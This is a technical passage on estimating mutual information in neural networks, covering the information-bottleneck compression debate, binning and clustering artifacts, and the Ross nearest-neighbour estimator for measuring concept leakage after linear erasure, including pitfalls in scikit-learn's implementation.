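The network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same list, and the binned input information is the entropy of the lists. It reaches 8.32 nats (12 bits) when all 4,096 inputs have different lists, and it falls when inputs share lists. A layer of d units with m bins per unit has m^d possible lists, so the entropy cannot exceed d ln m, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) point out in *Information Bottleneck*. For the two-unit layer, this limit is 6.80 nats, regardless of what the network has learned.

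Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated the training from 50 random starting points. Label information rose during the first few hundred passes through the data. Input information then fell slowly over thousands more passes, a phase they called compression. They attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the network on small random batches, and believed compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

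They had run every possible input through the network and knew the true probability of each label, so their figures contained no sampling error and any distortion came from the bins.

### Other activation functions and other bins

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. Because ReLU activations have no upper limit, they waited until training ended and placed 100 equal bins between the minimum and the largest activation that had occurred. Input information rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. A larger network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU when they estimated information by adding artificial noise instead of binning.

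A model with a single hidden unit shows why tanh and ReLU differ. The unit multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight and applies tanh. With a small weight, all activations lie near zero and occupy few bins. As the weight grows, they spread over more bins and the binned information rises. With a very large weight, almost every activation lies close to −1 or 1, so nearly all inputs share two bins and the information falls to about 1 bit. Training usually makes weights grow, so the binned information of tanh units rises and then falls. A ReLU unit sends half the inputs to zero and spreads the other half more widely as the weight grows, so its binned information keeps rising.

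Saxe and colleagues also kept the tanh network and changed only the bins. They spaced the bin edges evenly in the unit's input rather than its output, which makes the bins very narrow where the output is near −1 or 1. Compression disappeared from most layers. When they binned at the full precision of the computer's numbers, input information stayed at 12 bits in most layers throughout training, and fell only in the smallest layers near the end.

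Lorenzen and colleagues recount that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the public review forum that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and produced a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried a nearest-neighbour estimator and still found no compression in their ReLU networks.

*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) traced part of the disagreement to the fixed range of the ReLU bins. The largest activation can differ a hundredfold between layers and between stages of training. If one range covers them all, every activation in some layers falls into the lowest bin at some stages. Such a layer then seems to gain information when its activations have only grown larger.

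They set new bin edges for each layer at each stage so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values, then formed lists of bin numbers as before. They trained networks with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units on the original task, again from 50 starting points. Some ReLU networks now compressed and others did not, and their average curve was nearly flat. On average, tanh networks compressed most, but networks using any of several activation functions with no upper limit also compressed. Penalising large weights produced clear compression in ReLU networks too.

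### What the curves measured

None of these curves could have shown a change in the true input information. In a deterministic network with a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, different inputs almost always produce different activations, though the difference may be tiny. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the true input information is therefore infinite if the input is continuous, and equal to the input's entropy throughout training if the input takes a finite number of values. For the 4,096-pattern task, that entropy is 8.32 nats, and the binned curves approached it as Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller.

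To find out what did change, they added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and use, which makes the true input information finite. In a tanh network of the original design, with noise of standard deviation 0.005, input information rose while the activations for different inputs moved apart and fell when activations from the same class formed tight clusters. The entropy of the binned activations had different values but rose and fell with it. Constraining the weight matrices to stay close to orthonormal prevented both the clustering and the compression, and the constrained network classified 98% of test inputs correctly, compared with 97% without the constraint.

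So in a deterministic network, the binned input information measures how tightly the activations cluster, at a resolution the analyst chooses. The fall with tanh and the rise with ReLU were both accurate observations about the network, but calling the measure "information" suggested a loss of information that had not occurred.

### Where the original claims stand

A compression phase is not a general feature of training. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed 20 sets of experiments, of which six found compression, five did not, and nine gave mixed results. The experiments used different estimators, and Geiger argues that their results cannot conflict directly because they measured different things. Lorenzen and colleagues computed the information exactly in low-precision networks, and found compression in the last hidden layer with tanh but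 in no hidden layer with ReLU. The original observation was therefore not just an artifact of binning.

The explanation that random batches cause compression has less support. Saxe and colleagues removed the randomness by training tanh networks on the full data set at every step, and compression was just as strong.

Evidence that compression helps networks to generalise remains weak. Chelombiev and colleagues found that compression correlated positively with generalisation only in the output layer. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks whose activations take only two values, so their mutual information with the input is finite without added bins. Compression late in training was common but did not consistently accompany better accuracy on new data. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and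 their applications* (2026) repeat the critics' point that finite values in an information plane generally depend on an added choice such as binning or noise.

### What carries over to a concept label

The most damaging criticism, that the true mutual information is infinite or constant, does not apply to concept leakage. The mutual information with the label is at most H(Z), and its true value can fall when an eraser edits the representation.

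If the analyst treats the data set as the whole population, the label information is again constant. It equals H(Z) in every layer, because each representation identifies its input and therefore its label. It would still equal H(Z) after linear erasure, because two samples remain distinct unless they differ only in the directions that the eraser removes. Leakage can be zero only with respect to the wider population from which the samples came. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby could treat their inputs as the population because no others existed, but a set of 10,000 biographies is a sample from a larger population.

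The estimate for a whole layer depends on geometry just as the estimate for a single activation does. Geiger illustrates this with 512 samples from four equally common classes, each forming a cluster. Bins that keep the clusters apart give the correct label information, ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Bins wider than the gaps between clusters give almost zero. Shrinking the activations while keeping the bins fixed also reduces the estimate to almost zero, as it does for a single activation.

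The adaptive bins of Chelombiev and colleagues fix this problem only when the activations of all units in a layer shrink together. The method pools the values of all units in the layer to choose a single set of bin edges, so a unit whose activations shrink more than its neighbours' still loses resolution. Setting the edges separately for each unit avoids this.

Comparisons of binned estimates between layers are also unreliable. Information cannot increase from one layer to the next, but binned information can, because the network passes on the original activations and not the binned ones. Geiger cites a network with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units in which the third layer had less estimated input information than the fourth throughout training, although the fourth receives everything through the third. The fourth layer was wider, so it had more cells to spread its samples over.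 Binned label information can rise in the same way, so a higher leakage estimate at a later layer does not prove that the network has recovered an erased concept.

Estimates of label information can also be far too low. Geiger found that a noise-based estimate put the label information in one digit classifier's last layer at about 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, even though the classifier was right 96.93% of the time. By Fano's inequality, which relates errors to information, that accuracy on ten equally common classes requires the layer to contain at least 2.1 nats of label information. The artificial noise was probably too strong and blurred the classes together.

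### More cells than samples

Joint binning fails most severely because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units. Thirty bins on each of five units make 30⁵ = 24.3 million cells. If 10,000 samples are spread evenly over them, only about two pairs will share a cell. Nearly every sample is then alone in its cell, so the plug-in estimate approaches H(Z), as it does for a single activation with one sample per bin.

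The table shows how quickly this happens with 10,000 samples, two equally common classes, and five units whose values spread evenly over the cells. We assume an eraser has removed all information about the class, so the true mutual information is zero in every case.

| Bins per unit | Cells | Samples per cell | Average plug-in estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 313 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 0.055 |
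| 6 | 7,776 | 1.3 | 0.384 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.660 |
| 30 | 24,300,000 | 0.0004 | 0.693 |

In the last row, the estimate is 0.693 nats after perfect erasure and would have been the same before it, so the eraser appears to have removed none of the concept. Bias correction doesn't help, because the leading-error formula for a single activation would subtract 1,215 nats with all cells counted.

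Real activations are less evenly spread because correlated units and saturated tanh units occupy fewer cells. This delays the problem, but real layers are also far wider than five units. With 14 units, even two bins per unit give 16,384 cells, more than the number of samples. Goldfeld and colleagues examined a network with a layer of 128 tanh units, trained on the digit images, and split each unit into two bins at zero. The entropy of every binned layer was close to ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats, the largest value that 10,000 samples allow, throughout training. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that for units with two values, about 800 samples are enough for reliable entropy estimates in layers of up to seven units, and 10,000 samples in layers of up to ten.

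Li and Liu (2019), in *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on digits and on pictures of clothing. Using 10,000 samples, they sorted each layer's activations into bins of width 0.67 and treated the layer's full binned output as one symbol. For every convolutional layer, the estimated mutual information was about log₂ 10,000 with the input and about H(Z) with the label. They concluded that these layers capture almost all information about the label.

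That may well be true, since an image of a digit nearly always determines the digit. But once every sample has its own cell, the method returns H(Z) for any labels, even random ones. Shuffling the labels and repeating the estimate reveals the problem. An entropy near ln N for the binned representation is another warning sign, because it means that nearly all N samples are alone in their cells.

Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019), in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, write that the saturation of input information seems to be an estimation error caused by too few samples per bin, but is connected to the deeper fact that the true value is infinite. For a concept label, the true value is finite, and saturation at H(Z) after erasure is purely an estimation error that a sufficiently large sample would remove.

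For wide layers, that sample is too large to collect, and methods without bins have a similar difficulty. Goldfeld and colleagues proved that the number of samples their noise-based problem requires grows exponentially with the layer's width. Even for the small tanh network, their guarantee required 4 billion samples to keep the error to about 0.8 nats, although 4 million gave stable results in practice. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a multivariate estimator that researchers applied to convolutional networks in 2020 did not scale to layers as wide as those of VGG or ResNet, two standard image classifiers.

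### One unit at a time

Binning each unit separately keeps the number of cells small. In the 128-unit layer, where joint binning gave a constant, Goldfeld and colleagues found that the entropy of single units fell. The average decline was at least 0.002 nats per pass through the data at every bin size they tried between 0.0001 and 0.1.

For leakage, a layer contains at least as much information about the label as any one of its units, because each unit is a function of the layer. The highest single-unit estimate is therefore a lower bound on the layer's information, apart from sampling error and the bias from picking the largest of many estimates. The sum over units is neither an upper nor a lower bound. If 100 units are copies of one another, for example, the sum counts the same information 100 times.

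The sum can also miss all the information that the activations carry about the class. Suppose two activations, A and B, are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The class is 1 if their signs differ and 0 if they agree (exclusive-or).

| | B = −1 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = −1 | class 0 | class 1 |
| A = 1 | class 1 | class 0 |

Both classes are equally likely whatever the value of A, and the same holds for B. Each activation alone therefore carries zero information about the class, but together they determine it, so the joint information is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The classes differ only in the correlation between A and B, which is 1 in class 0 and −1 in class 1. Mean-matching erasure does not remove this information. Both activations already average zero in each class, so LEACE would return the representation unchanged.

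Per-unit estimates also depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the two activations by 45 degrees gives the new activations (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. In class 0 the first is always ±1.41 and the second is zero, and in class 1 it is the other way round, so either one is enough to determine the class. The rotation raises each per-unit estimate from zero to its maximum without changing the joint information. An analyst who bins single units should therefore try more than one set of axes, such as the units themselves and the principal components (the directions of greatest variance).

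Binning pairs of units would find the exclusive-or leak directly. A representation of 768 units has 294,528 pairs, and with four bins per unit, each pair has only 16 cells. For a binary concept and 10,000 samples, about one pair would exceed 0.0027 nats by chance when nothing leaks, so a leak of a few hundredths of a nat in any pair would stand out. Pairwise binning can still miss a label that depends on the signs of three units, because every pair of them is uninformative.

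### Clustering before counting

Cluster-then-count estimates use the whole layer but limit the number of cells directly. The analyst groups the representations into C clusters, usually with k-means, which places C centres to minimise the squared distance from each sample to its nearest centre. Each sample's cluster number then replaces its bin in the plug-in formula. Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, describes using this procedure to compare layers of speech models with discrete labels such as phones, the sounds that make up words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) uses between 50 and 200 clusters for the hidden representations of text classifiers.

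The sampling error now depends on the number of clusters rather than the width of the layer. With 200 clusters, two labels and 10,000 samples, the leading error is about 199/20,000 = 0.01 nats. With 1,000 samples it is 0.1 nats, and with 10,000 samples and 40 labels it is 0.39 nats, so a fine-grained concept needs fewer clusters or more data. Unlike supervised binning, k-means doesn't use the labels. If the layer carries no information about the labels, they are independent of the clusters even though both come from the same samples, and the usual correction and chi-squared test remain valid when the clusters are large enough.

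The drawback is that k-means splits the data mainly along the activations that vary most, even if they are unrelated to the concept. Four clusters at the four corners of the exclusive-or example recover the full 0.693 nats. If we add a third activation that is unrelated to the class and spread evenly over [−20, 20], the four clusters will instead divide that activation's range into four slices. Each slice will contain both classes in equal numbers, so the estimate will be zero apart from sampling error. Rescaling every activation to the same variance before clustering prevents this failure, but hundreds of irrelevant activations can still outweigh two relevant ones.

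Linear erasure makes the problem more likely because it reduces variance in the directions that covaried with the concept, so what remains of the concept may lie where k-means is least likely to place a boundary. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, as Pasad notes, and no value suits every layer. An estimate that stays high after bias correction and passes a shuffled-label test is good evidence of a leak, but a low estimate may only mean that the clusters reflect something other than the concept.

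## The Ross estimator: nearest neighbours with discrete labels

The Ross estimator gives each sample its own neighbourhood, just wide enough to contain k other samples with the same label, whereas binning and clustering count the samples in a fixed set of cells. The estimator applies to a single activation or a whole vector, as long as the label is discrete.

Suppose there are N samples, of which N_z have label z. The analyst chooses a small whole number k and, for each sample, does the following:

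1. Find its k-th nearest neighbour among the other samples with the same label, and record the distance.
2. Count the other samples of any label within that distance. This count, m, includes the k-th neighbour itself, so it is at least k.
3. Compute ψ(N) − ψ(N_z) + ψ(k) − ψ(m).

The average of these terms over all samples is the leakage estimate in nats.

ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The estimator uses it only at whole numbers, where ψ(1) = −0.577 and ψ(n + 1) = ψ(n) + 1/n. Hence ψ(2) = 0.423, ψ(3) = 0.923 and ψ(4) = 1.256. For large n, ψ(n) is close to ln n − 1/(2n), so each term is roughly the logarithm of (k/N_z) ÷ (m/N). This ratio is the share of the class that lies in the neighbourhood divided by the share of the whole sample that does, so it estimates p(x|z)/p(x).

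Using plain logarithms instead of ψ would bias the estimate when k is small. Suppose that two equally common labels are unrelated to the activation and the sample is large. With k = 1, m is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. The estimate averages zero, as it should, only if the term in m averages ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The average of ln m is 0.508, so the estimate would be too high by 0.185 nats. The average of ψ(m) − ψ(1) is exactly ln 2, which removes this error.

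### Derivation from an entropy estimate

The formula comes from an entropy estimate that Kozachenko and Leonenko published in 1987. Take n samples from a density f, and draw a ball around one of them that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour. Let p be the probability that a new sample falls inside the ball. We don't know p, but for every density it has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n − 1 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average of ln p is therefore ψ(k) − ψ(n), a step that *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking* (2025) also sets out.

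The next step assumes that the density is constant inside the ball, as *Learning non-parametric Markov networks with mutual information* (2017) notes. Then p equals f(x) times the ball's volume V, and

ln f(x) ≈ ψ(k) − ψ(n) − ln V.

Averaging this over the samples and changing the sign gives the Kozachenko–Leonenko entropy estimate. Ross uses the formula twice at each sample, with the same ball. Within the class, the ball reaches the k-th neighbour among N_z samples. In the full data set, it reaches the m-th neighbour among N samples. So

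ln p(x|z) ≈ ψ(k) − ψ(N_z) − ln V

ln p(x) ≈ ψ(m) − ψ(N) − ln V.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the term in step 3. The volume cancels, and with it the number of dimensions.

An analyst could instead use the k-th neighbour in both cases, but the ball for the full data set would then usually be smaller than the ball for the class. For two continuous variables, *MIC* (2008) explains that the errors depend mainly on the neighbour distances, so errors made at different distances are unlikely to cancel. With a shared ball, a slope in density common to all classes affects both estimates equally. Ross describes the cancellation as partial, because a slope that differs between classes still causes an error.

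Sharing the ball also weakens the assumption, because only the label proportions have to be constant within it. If a fraction q of the samples near x share its label, then in a large data set ψ(m) averages ψ(k) − ln q, however the density varies within the ball. In the two-uniforms example, a class 1 sample well inside [−1, 1] has q = 1/3, and its term averages ln 2 − ln 3 = −0.405, the exact log ratio for such samples.

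### Six samples by hand

Suppose k = 1, three samples with label A have activations 0.0, 0.3 and 0.9, and three with label B have activations 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0. The first part of every term is ψ(6) − ψ(3) = 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.783.

| Sample | Distance to nearest sample with the same label | m | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.783 |
| A, 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | −0.217 |
| A, 0.9 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.217 |
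| B, 0.5 | 1.1 | 4 | −1.050 |
| B, 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.783 |
| B, 2.0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.783 |

The B sample at 0.5 lies among the A samples. Its neighbourhood has to extend to 1.6 to reach another B, so it includes all three A samples. The estimate is the average of the last column, 0.144 nats. With k = 2, it is 0.131 nats.

Six samples are far too few to show leakage. These six positions can be split into two classes of three in ten ways. The estimates for the ten splits average exactly zero and range from −0.467 to 0.533, and four of them are at least 0.144.

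The average is zero for any data set without tied distances in which every class has more than k samples. If the label is independent of the activation, the class and the full data set have the same density, so the ball around a sample has the same probability p in both. The class gives ψ(k) − ψ(N_z) for the average of ln p, and the full data set gives the average of ψ(m) − ψ(N). These are equal, so the terms average zero. This argument doesn't depend on a constant density, a large sample or a low dimension.

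In *Estimating Mutual Information*, Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger found the same behaviour numerically for their estimator, which takes two continuous variables. For concept erasure, this behaviour is the Ross estimator's main advantage over a histogram. When an activation is perfectly erased, the plug-in estimate from 200 samples in 40 bins averages 0.116 nats. The Ross estimate averages zero, though any single estimate may be positive or negative.

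At the other extreme, the classes are completely separated and every m equals k. The estimate then reaches its maximum, ψ(N) minus the average of ψ(N_z) over the samples. With K classes, this maximum exceeds the label entropy by about (K − 1)/(2N). For the six samples it is 0.783 nats, compared with a label entropy of 0.693. For 200 samples in two classes, the excess is only 0.0025 nats.

### Ross's simulations and the choice of k

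Ross tested the estimator and the binning method on the same square-wave and Gaussian data sets, of 400 and 10,000 samples. The three labels occurred in proportions of about 10:5:2. For each k in a range of low values, Ross plotted the median estimate and the 10th-to-90th percentile range against the exact mutual information.

Low values of k gave consistently good estimates for both distributions, whereas no single bin size worked well for both. Ross also wrote two programs, one for single numbers and one for vectors, and their results agreed exactly, which provides a check on the code. The test data were one-dimensional, so the simulations did not test accuracy on a whole layer.

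As with wider bins, a larger k lowers the sampling error but blurs the distribution more. With k = 3 and 200 samples of the two-uniforms activation, 100 per class, neighbourhoods extend about 0.03 from a class 0 sample and 0.06 from a class 1 sample. About 3% of class 0 samples and 6% of class 1 samples have a neighbourhood that crosses −1 or 1, where the label proportions change. With k = 30, these percentages rise to about 30% and 60%.

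*Estimating Mutual Information* gives the typical blurring error as a function of k/N, so for a fixed k the error shrinks as the number of data points N grows. Ross found that sampling error shrinks more slowly, and that blurring error was generally insignificant except in very small data sets.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, used the Ross estimator to choose test questions whose right or wrong answers were informative about a language model's overall score. They tried values of k from 3 to 9 and found that k = 5 worked best and that results became much worse above 7. Each sample was a model, and only 15 to 50 models were available at a time, so seven neighbours could be a large part of a class. They judged k by how well the chosen questions predicted scores, which depends more on ranking the questions correctly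 than on estimating their mutual information accurately in nats.

The same caution applies to *Estimating Mutual Information between Time Series and Temporal Event Sequences* (2026), which proposes a new estimator and compares it with Ross's for choosing informative features in tabular data. The new estimator did better in 89 of 120 combinations of data set, classifier and number of features. This is evidence about feature selection, and a method can rank features well while estimating inaccurately how much information each one carries.

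For a leakage estimate, k = 3 or 5 is a reasonable start. An analyst with thousands of samples per class can also try 10 or 20. If the estimate falls steadily as k rises, blurring is a likely cause, and the estimates from smaller k are closer to the truth.

### Leaks that neighbourhoods miss

The estimator can detect only patterns that are wider than its neighbourhoods. Suppose an activation is uniform on [0, 1] and the label switches between 0 and 1 a thousand times across that range, in stripes of equal width. The activation determines the label, so the true mutual information is 0.693 nats. But 200 samples lie about five stripes apart on average, so a sample's nearest neighbours are almost as likely to have one label as the other, and the estimate will be close to zero. Detecting the dependence would take many thousands of samples.

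In a wide layer, the neighbourhoods are large. A cube that contains 1% of a uniform distribution must span 1% of the range in one dimension, 63% of each range in 10 dimensions, and 99.4% of each range in 768 dimensions. Label proportions are unlikely to be constant over such a region.

The estimate can be badly wrong for the kind of leak that mean-matching erasure leaves. Suppose a layer has 768 independent Gaussian activations with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. The class can be inferred almost perfectly from the length of the vector, so the true mutual information is close to 0.693 nats. The squared distance between two samples is about 1,536 if both are in class 0, 3,840 if they are in different classes, and 6,144 if both are in class 1. A class 1 sample is therefore closer to every class 0 sample than to any other class 1 sample.

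With 100 samples per class and k = 3, each class 0 sample has m = 3 and a term of 0.696, while each class 1 sample has m = 103 and a term of −3.011. The estimate is −1.16 nats, even though the representation completely determines the class.

A value so far below zero is a sign of dependence, because independent data give estimates that scatter around zero. Comparing the estimate with those from shuffled labels would reveal the leak, but only if the analyst looked for unusually low values as well as high ones. Applying the estimator to the length of each vector, a single number, would give almost exactly the right answer. Because the length is a function of the representation, its information about the label is a lower bound on the layer's information about the label.

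Ross's derivation also requires that no activation value occurs twice. *On mutual information estimation for mixed-pair random variables* (2018) calls a discrete and a continuous variable a "good" pair if, in essence, the continuous one has a well-defined differential entropy for every value of the discrete one. ReLU activations fail this condition because they include exact zeros. Repeated values make some neighbour distances zero. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) warns that repeated values can cause a large bias unless the analyst handles them, for example by adding noise. Estimators for partly discrete activations handle repeated values directly.

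Every class needs more than k samples. Bowyer and colleagues set the whole estimate to zero if any class has too few, which could be mistaken for successful erasure of a rare concept.

### Scaling and erased directions

Multiplying a single activation by a constant changes all distances in proportion, so the Ross estimate stays the same. For a vector, multiplying one coordinate by a constant changes which samples are neighbours, so the estimate may change even though the true mutual information does not.

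To show this, we give the six samples above second activations, which are 0.1, 0.8 and 1.7 for the A samples and 0.4, 1.3 and 1.9 for the B samples, in the same order as before. The table shows the estimate with k = 1 and Euclidean distance.

| Second activation multiplied by | m for the six samples | Estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1, 2, 2, 4, 1, 1 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 1, 1 | −0.022 |
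| 100 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | −0.550 |

In the first row the second activation is too small to matter, and in the last it alone decides which samples are close.

The effect persists with a moderately larger sample. Suppose each of 200 samples of the two-uniforms activation also includes a second activation that is unrelated to the class. The estimate stays near 0.216 nats if the second activation has a very small range, but averages zero if the range is very large, because the neighbours then depend only on the unrelated activation. A few units with very large activations that are irrelevant to the concept can therefore hide a leak.

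Ross leaves the choice of distance to the user. As with k-means, giving every coordinate the same variance helps when a few high-variance units dominate the distance, but not when hundreds of units are irrelevant. No scaling is right in general, so a leak that appears under only one of several reasonable scalings is still worth checking against shuffled labels.

For a binary concept, linear erasure with LEACE removes one direction, so all the erased vectors lie in a subspace with one dimension fewer than the layer. They occupy no volume in the original space, so they have no density there, and a differential entropy computed in that space would be minus infinity. The Ross estimate is still usable because the volume and the dimension cancel from its formula, and the Euclidean distance between two erased vectors is the same in the full space as in the subspace.

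Rescaling after erasure can cause problems. Rounding error usually leaves a tiny amount of variation along the removed direction. Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation, which scales this variation up to match the other coordinates. The analyst should therefore discard directions with almost no variance before whitening.

Erasure also changes the estimate by changing the distances. If an eraser deleted the second activation in the last row of the table, the estimate would rise from −0.550 to 0.144 nats. Deleting an activation cannot increase the true mutual information, so a rise after erasure may mean that the removed direction had been masking information elsewhere in the vector and the estimate before erasure was too low.

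### The scikit-learn version

The scikit-learn function *mutual_info_classif* implements the Ross estimator in Python. It takes the labels and a table with one row per sample and one column per feature, and returns an estimate in nats for each feature. It uses k = 3 nearest neighbours by default.

The function estimates mutual information for each column separately. In the exclusive-or example, where two activations together determine the class but neither is informative alone, it would give an estimate near zero for both. Estimating mutual information for a whole layer requires a separate program, such as the vector version that Ross published in MATLAB.

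The source file, scikit-learn's *_mutual_info.py*, shows what happens to a column of continuous values in version 1.7.2:

1. The code divides the column by its standard deviation.
2. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰ times the column's mean absolute value if that mean exceeds 1.
3. It finds each sample's k-th neighbour within its class and counts the samples of any class within that distance. If a class has k or fewer samples, it uses a smaller k for that class, and it drops any label that occurs only once.
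4. It averages the terms of the Ross formula and replaces a negative result with zero.

Because the function treats columns separately, step 1 affects the estimate only through step 2, where it fixes the size of the noise relative to the spread of the activation. The noise separates repeated values so that no distance is exactly zero. This makes the choice of nearest neighbours random among samples that were equal.

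Whether the function uses the Ross formula depends on a setting that is easy to miss. By default, it treats the columns of an ordinary table as continuous, but those of a sparse matrix, a storage format that records only nonzero entries, as discrete. Researchers may well store ReLU activations in this format because so many are zero. The function then treats each distinct value as a separate category and returns a plug-in estimate.

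Suppose an activation is zero for half the samples, takes a different value for each of the others, and is unrelated to a balanced binary label. Each nonzero value occurs only once, so treating the values as discrete makes each one appear to identify its label perfectly. The estimate is about 0.347 nats, half the label entropy, although the true mutual information is zero. Converting the sparse matrix to a dense array avoids this. Marking the columns as continuous without converting the matrix produces an error, because the function does not allow continuous columns in a sparse matrix.

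### Averages of clipped estimates

Clipping replaces negative estimates with zero, which the documentation justifies because true mutual information cannot be negative. This is harmless if the reader only wants to know whether a single activation leaks a lot. But unclipped estimates for erased activations average zero only because negative errors offset positive ones, so clipping raises the average above zero.

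Suppose the unclipped estimates for perfectly erased units follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. Clipping negative estimates to zero raises the mean to 0.02/√(2π) ≈ 0.008 nats. Summed over 768 units, this gives about 6.1 nats of apparent leakage about a label whose entropy may be only 0.693 nats. Averaging over more units does not remove the bias, because the average of the clipped values settles at 0.008 nats instead of zero. Using more samples reduces the bias by narrowing the spread of the estimates.

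Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels gives a baseline with similar inflation, but subtracting it from every unit's estimate overcorrects the units that leak. With the same scatter, a unit whose true value is 0.02 nats has a clipped mean of 0.0217, which is inflated by only 0.0017. Subtracting a baseline of 0.008 would leave 0.0137 and understate the leak by almost a third. Removing the clipping step from the code avoids both the inflation and the overcorrection. The results table may then include a few negative estimates, which are easy to explain.

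Clipping also hides how wrong an estimate is. The documentation's example applies the function to 100 samples with ten features, of which four carry information about the class and six are noise. The function returns 0.589, 0.107, 0.196 and 0.097 for the four informative features and zero for the rest. The unclipped values behind those zeros could have been −0.001 or −0.1, and the output doesn't show which. For the 768-unit Gaussian layer above, a whole-layer implementation with the same clipping step would turn −1.16 nats into zero, so a layer that leaks the concept completely would appear to have had it fully erased.

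Clipping affects rankings less. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for units that respond to a single medical concept in TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data. They scored each of 2,304 units by the fraction of units with at least as much estimated information about the concept. Clipping would leave the top of such a ranking unchanged and only create ties at the bottom, but most units should be at the bottom after erasure.

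### Consistency and kernel alternatives

Ross derived and tested the estimator but did not prove that its estimates converge to the true value as the number of samples grows. Bulinski and Dimitrov (2018), in *Statistical estimation of the Shannon entropy*, proved convergence for the underlying Kozachenko–Leonenko entropy estimate under broad conditions, which any Gaussian vector with a full-rank covariance matrix meets. Their result supports estimating the entropy of the full data set and of each class separately, using a fixed number of neighbours for each estimate. It does not carry over directly to Ross's version, in which m varies from sample to sample.

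*Statistical Estimation of Conditional Shannon Entropy* (Bulinski and Kozhevin, 2018) gives a proof for discrete labels, using an estimator that reverses Ross's design. The estimator sets the radius at the k-th nearest neighbour of any label, then counts the neighbours within it that share the sample's label. If this count is c, the sample contributes ln k − ln(c + 1) to an estimate of the conditional entropy H(Z|X). Subtracting the average contribution from the label entropy gives an estimate of the mutual information.

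Bulinski and Kozhevin proved that the expected squared error of the conditional entropy estimate goes to zero if k grows in proportion to N raised to a power between 0 and 1, such as √N. They assume that each class has a density that is positive almost everywhere and does not vary too sharply, and that the logarithm of the overall density has a finite moment of order slightly above 2. Gaussian classes meet these conditions if their covariance matrices have full rank. Linearly erased vectors therefore do not meet them in the layer's original coordinates, but can within the subspace they occupy. The two-uniforms example does not meet them because class 0 has zero density beyond ±1.

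The growing k is essential because this design uses logarithms without a digamma correction. For a perfectly erased activation with two equally common classes and a large sample, k = 3 gives an average conditional entropy of 0.253 nats instead of the true 0.693, so the leakage estimate is 0.440 nats. With k = 100, the leakage estimate falls to about 0.015 nats. An analyst who used the low k that suits Ross's formula would find a large leak in every representation.

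*Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information for Mixed Model* (Bulinski and Kozhevin, 2021) extends the proofs to several estimates of mutual information itself. In its simulations with logistic regression models, the new estimates had some advantages.

All these theorems keep the distribution fixed while the sample grows. Gorle and Weissman (2026), in *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*, instead study the estimator of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger on pairs of Gaussian vectors whose dependence strengthens as the sample grows. They show that if N × e^(−I) approaches a positive constant, where I is the true mutual information in nats, the random scatter vanishes but a fixed error can remain. With a concept label that has K values, N × e^(−I) cannot approach a constant, because I is at most ln K, so N × e^(−I) is at least N/K, which grows with the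 sample.

Kernel density estimation is another way to estimate the two densities. It places a small bump on each of the other samples, with a chosen width called the bandwidth, and adds up the bumps at x. Doing this once with samples from the same class and once with all samples gives estimates of p(x|z) and p(x), and the average log ratio of the two estimates the mutual information. *A Measure of Dependence Between Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2017) proposes an estimator of this kind for dividing a sequence into statistically different segments. The bandwidth controls how local the estimate is, as k does in Ross's method, but it does not automatically shrink where samples are dense, as the distance to the kth neighbour does.

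Moon, Sricharan and Hero (2017) showed in *Ensemble Estimation of Mutual Information* that, with d continuous dimensions and the best bandwidth, the bias of the simple version of such an estimator falls in proportion to N^(−1/(d + 1)). Halving the bias takes four times as many samples in one dimension and 1,024 times as many in nine.

One way to reduce the bias is to compute the estimate at many bandwidths, typically 30 to 60, and combine the results with weights that cancel the leading bias terms. The mean squared error then falls in proportion to 1/N in any dimension d, provided that the class densities are smooth enough. The basic version requires at least d derivatives, and a refined version that covers ordinary mutual information requires more than d/2. For a layer of 768 units, even the refined version requires more than 384 derivatives, which nobody can check from data. The proof also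 assumes that the activations stay within a bounded region and that the densities do not approach zero there.

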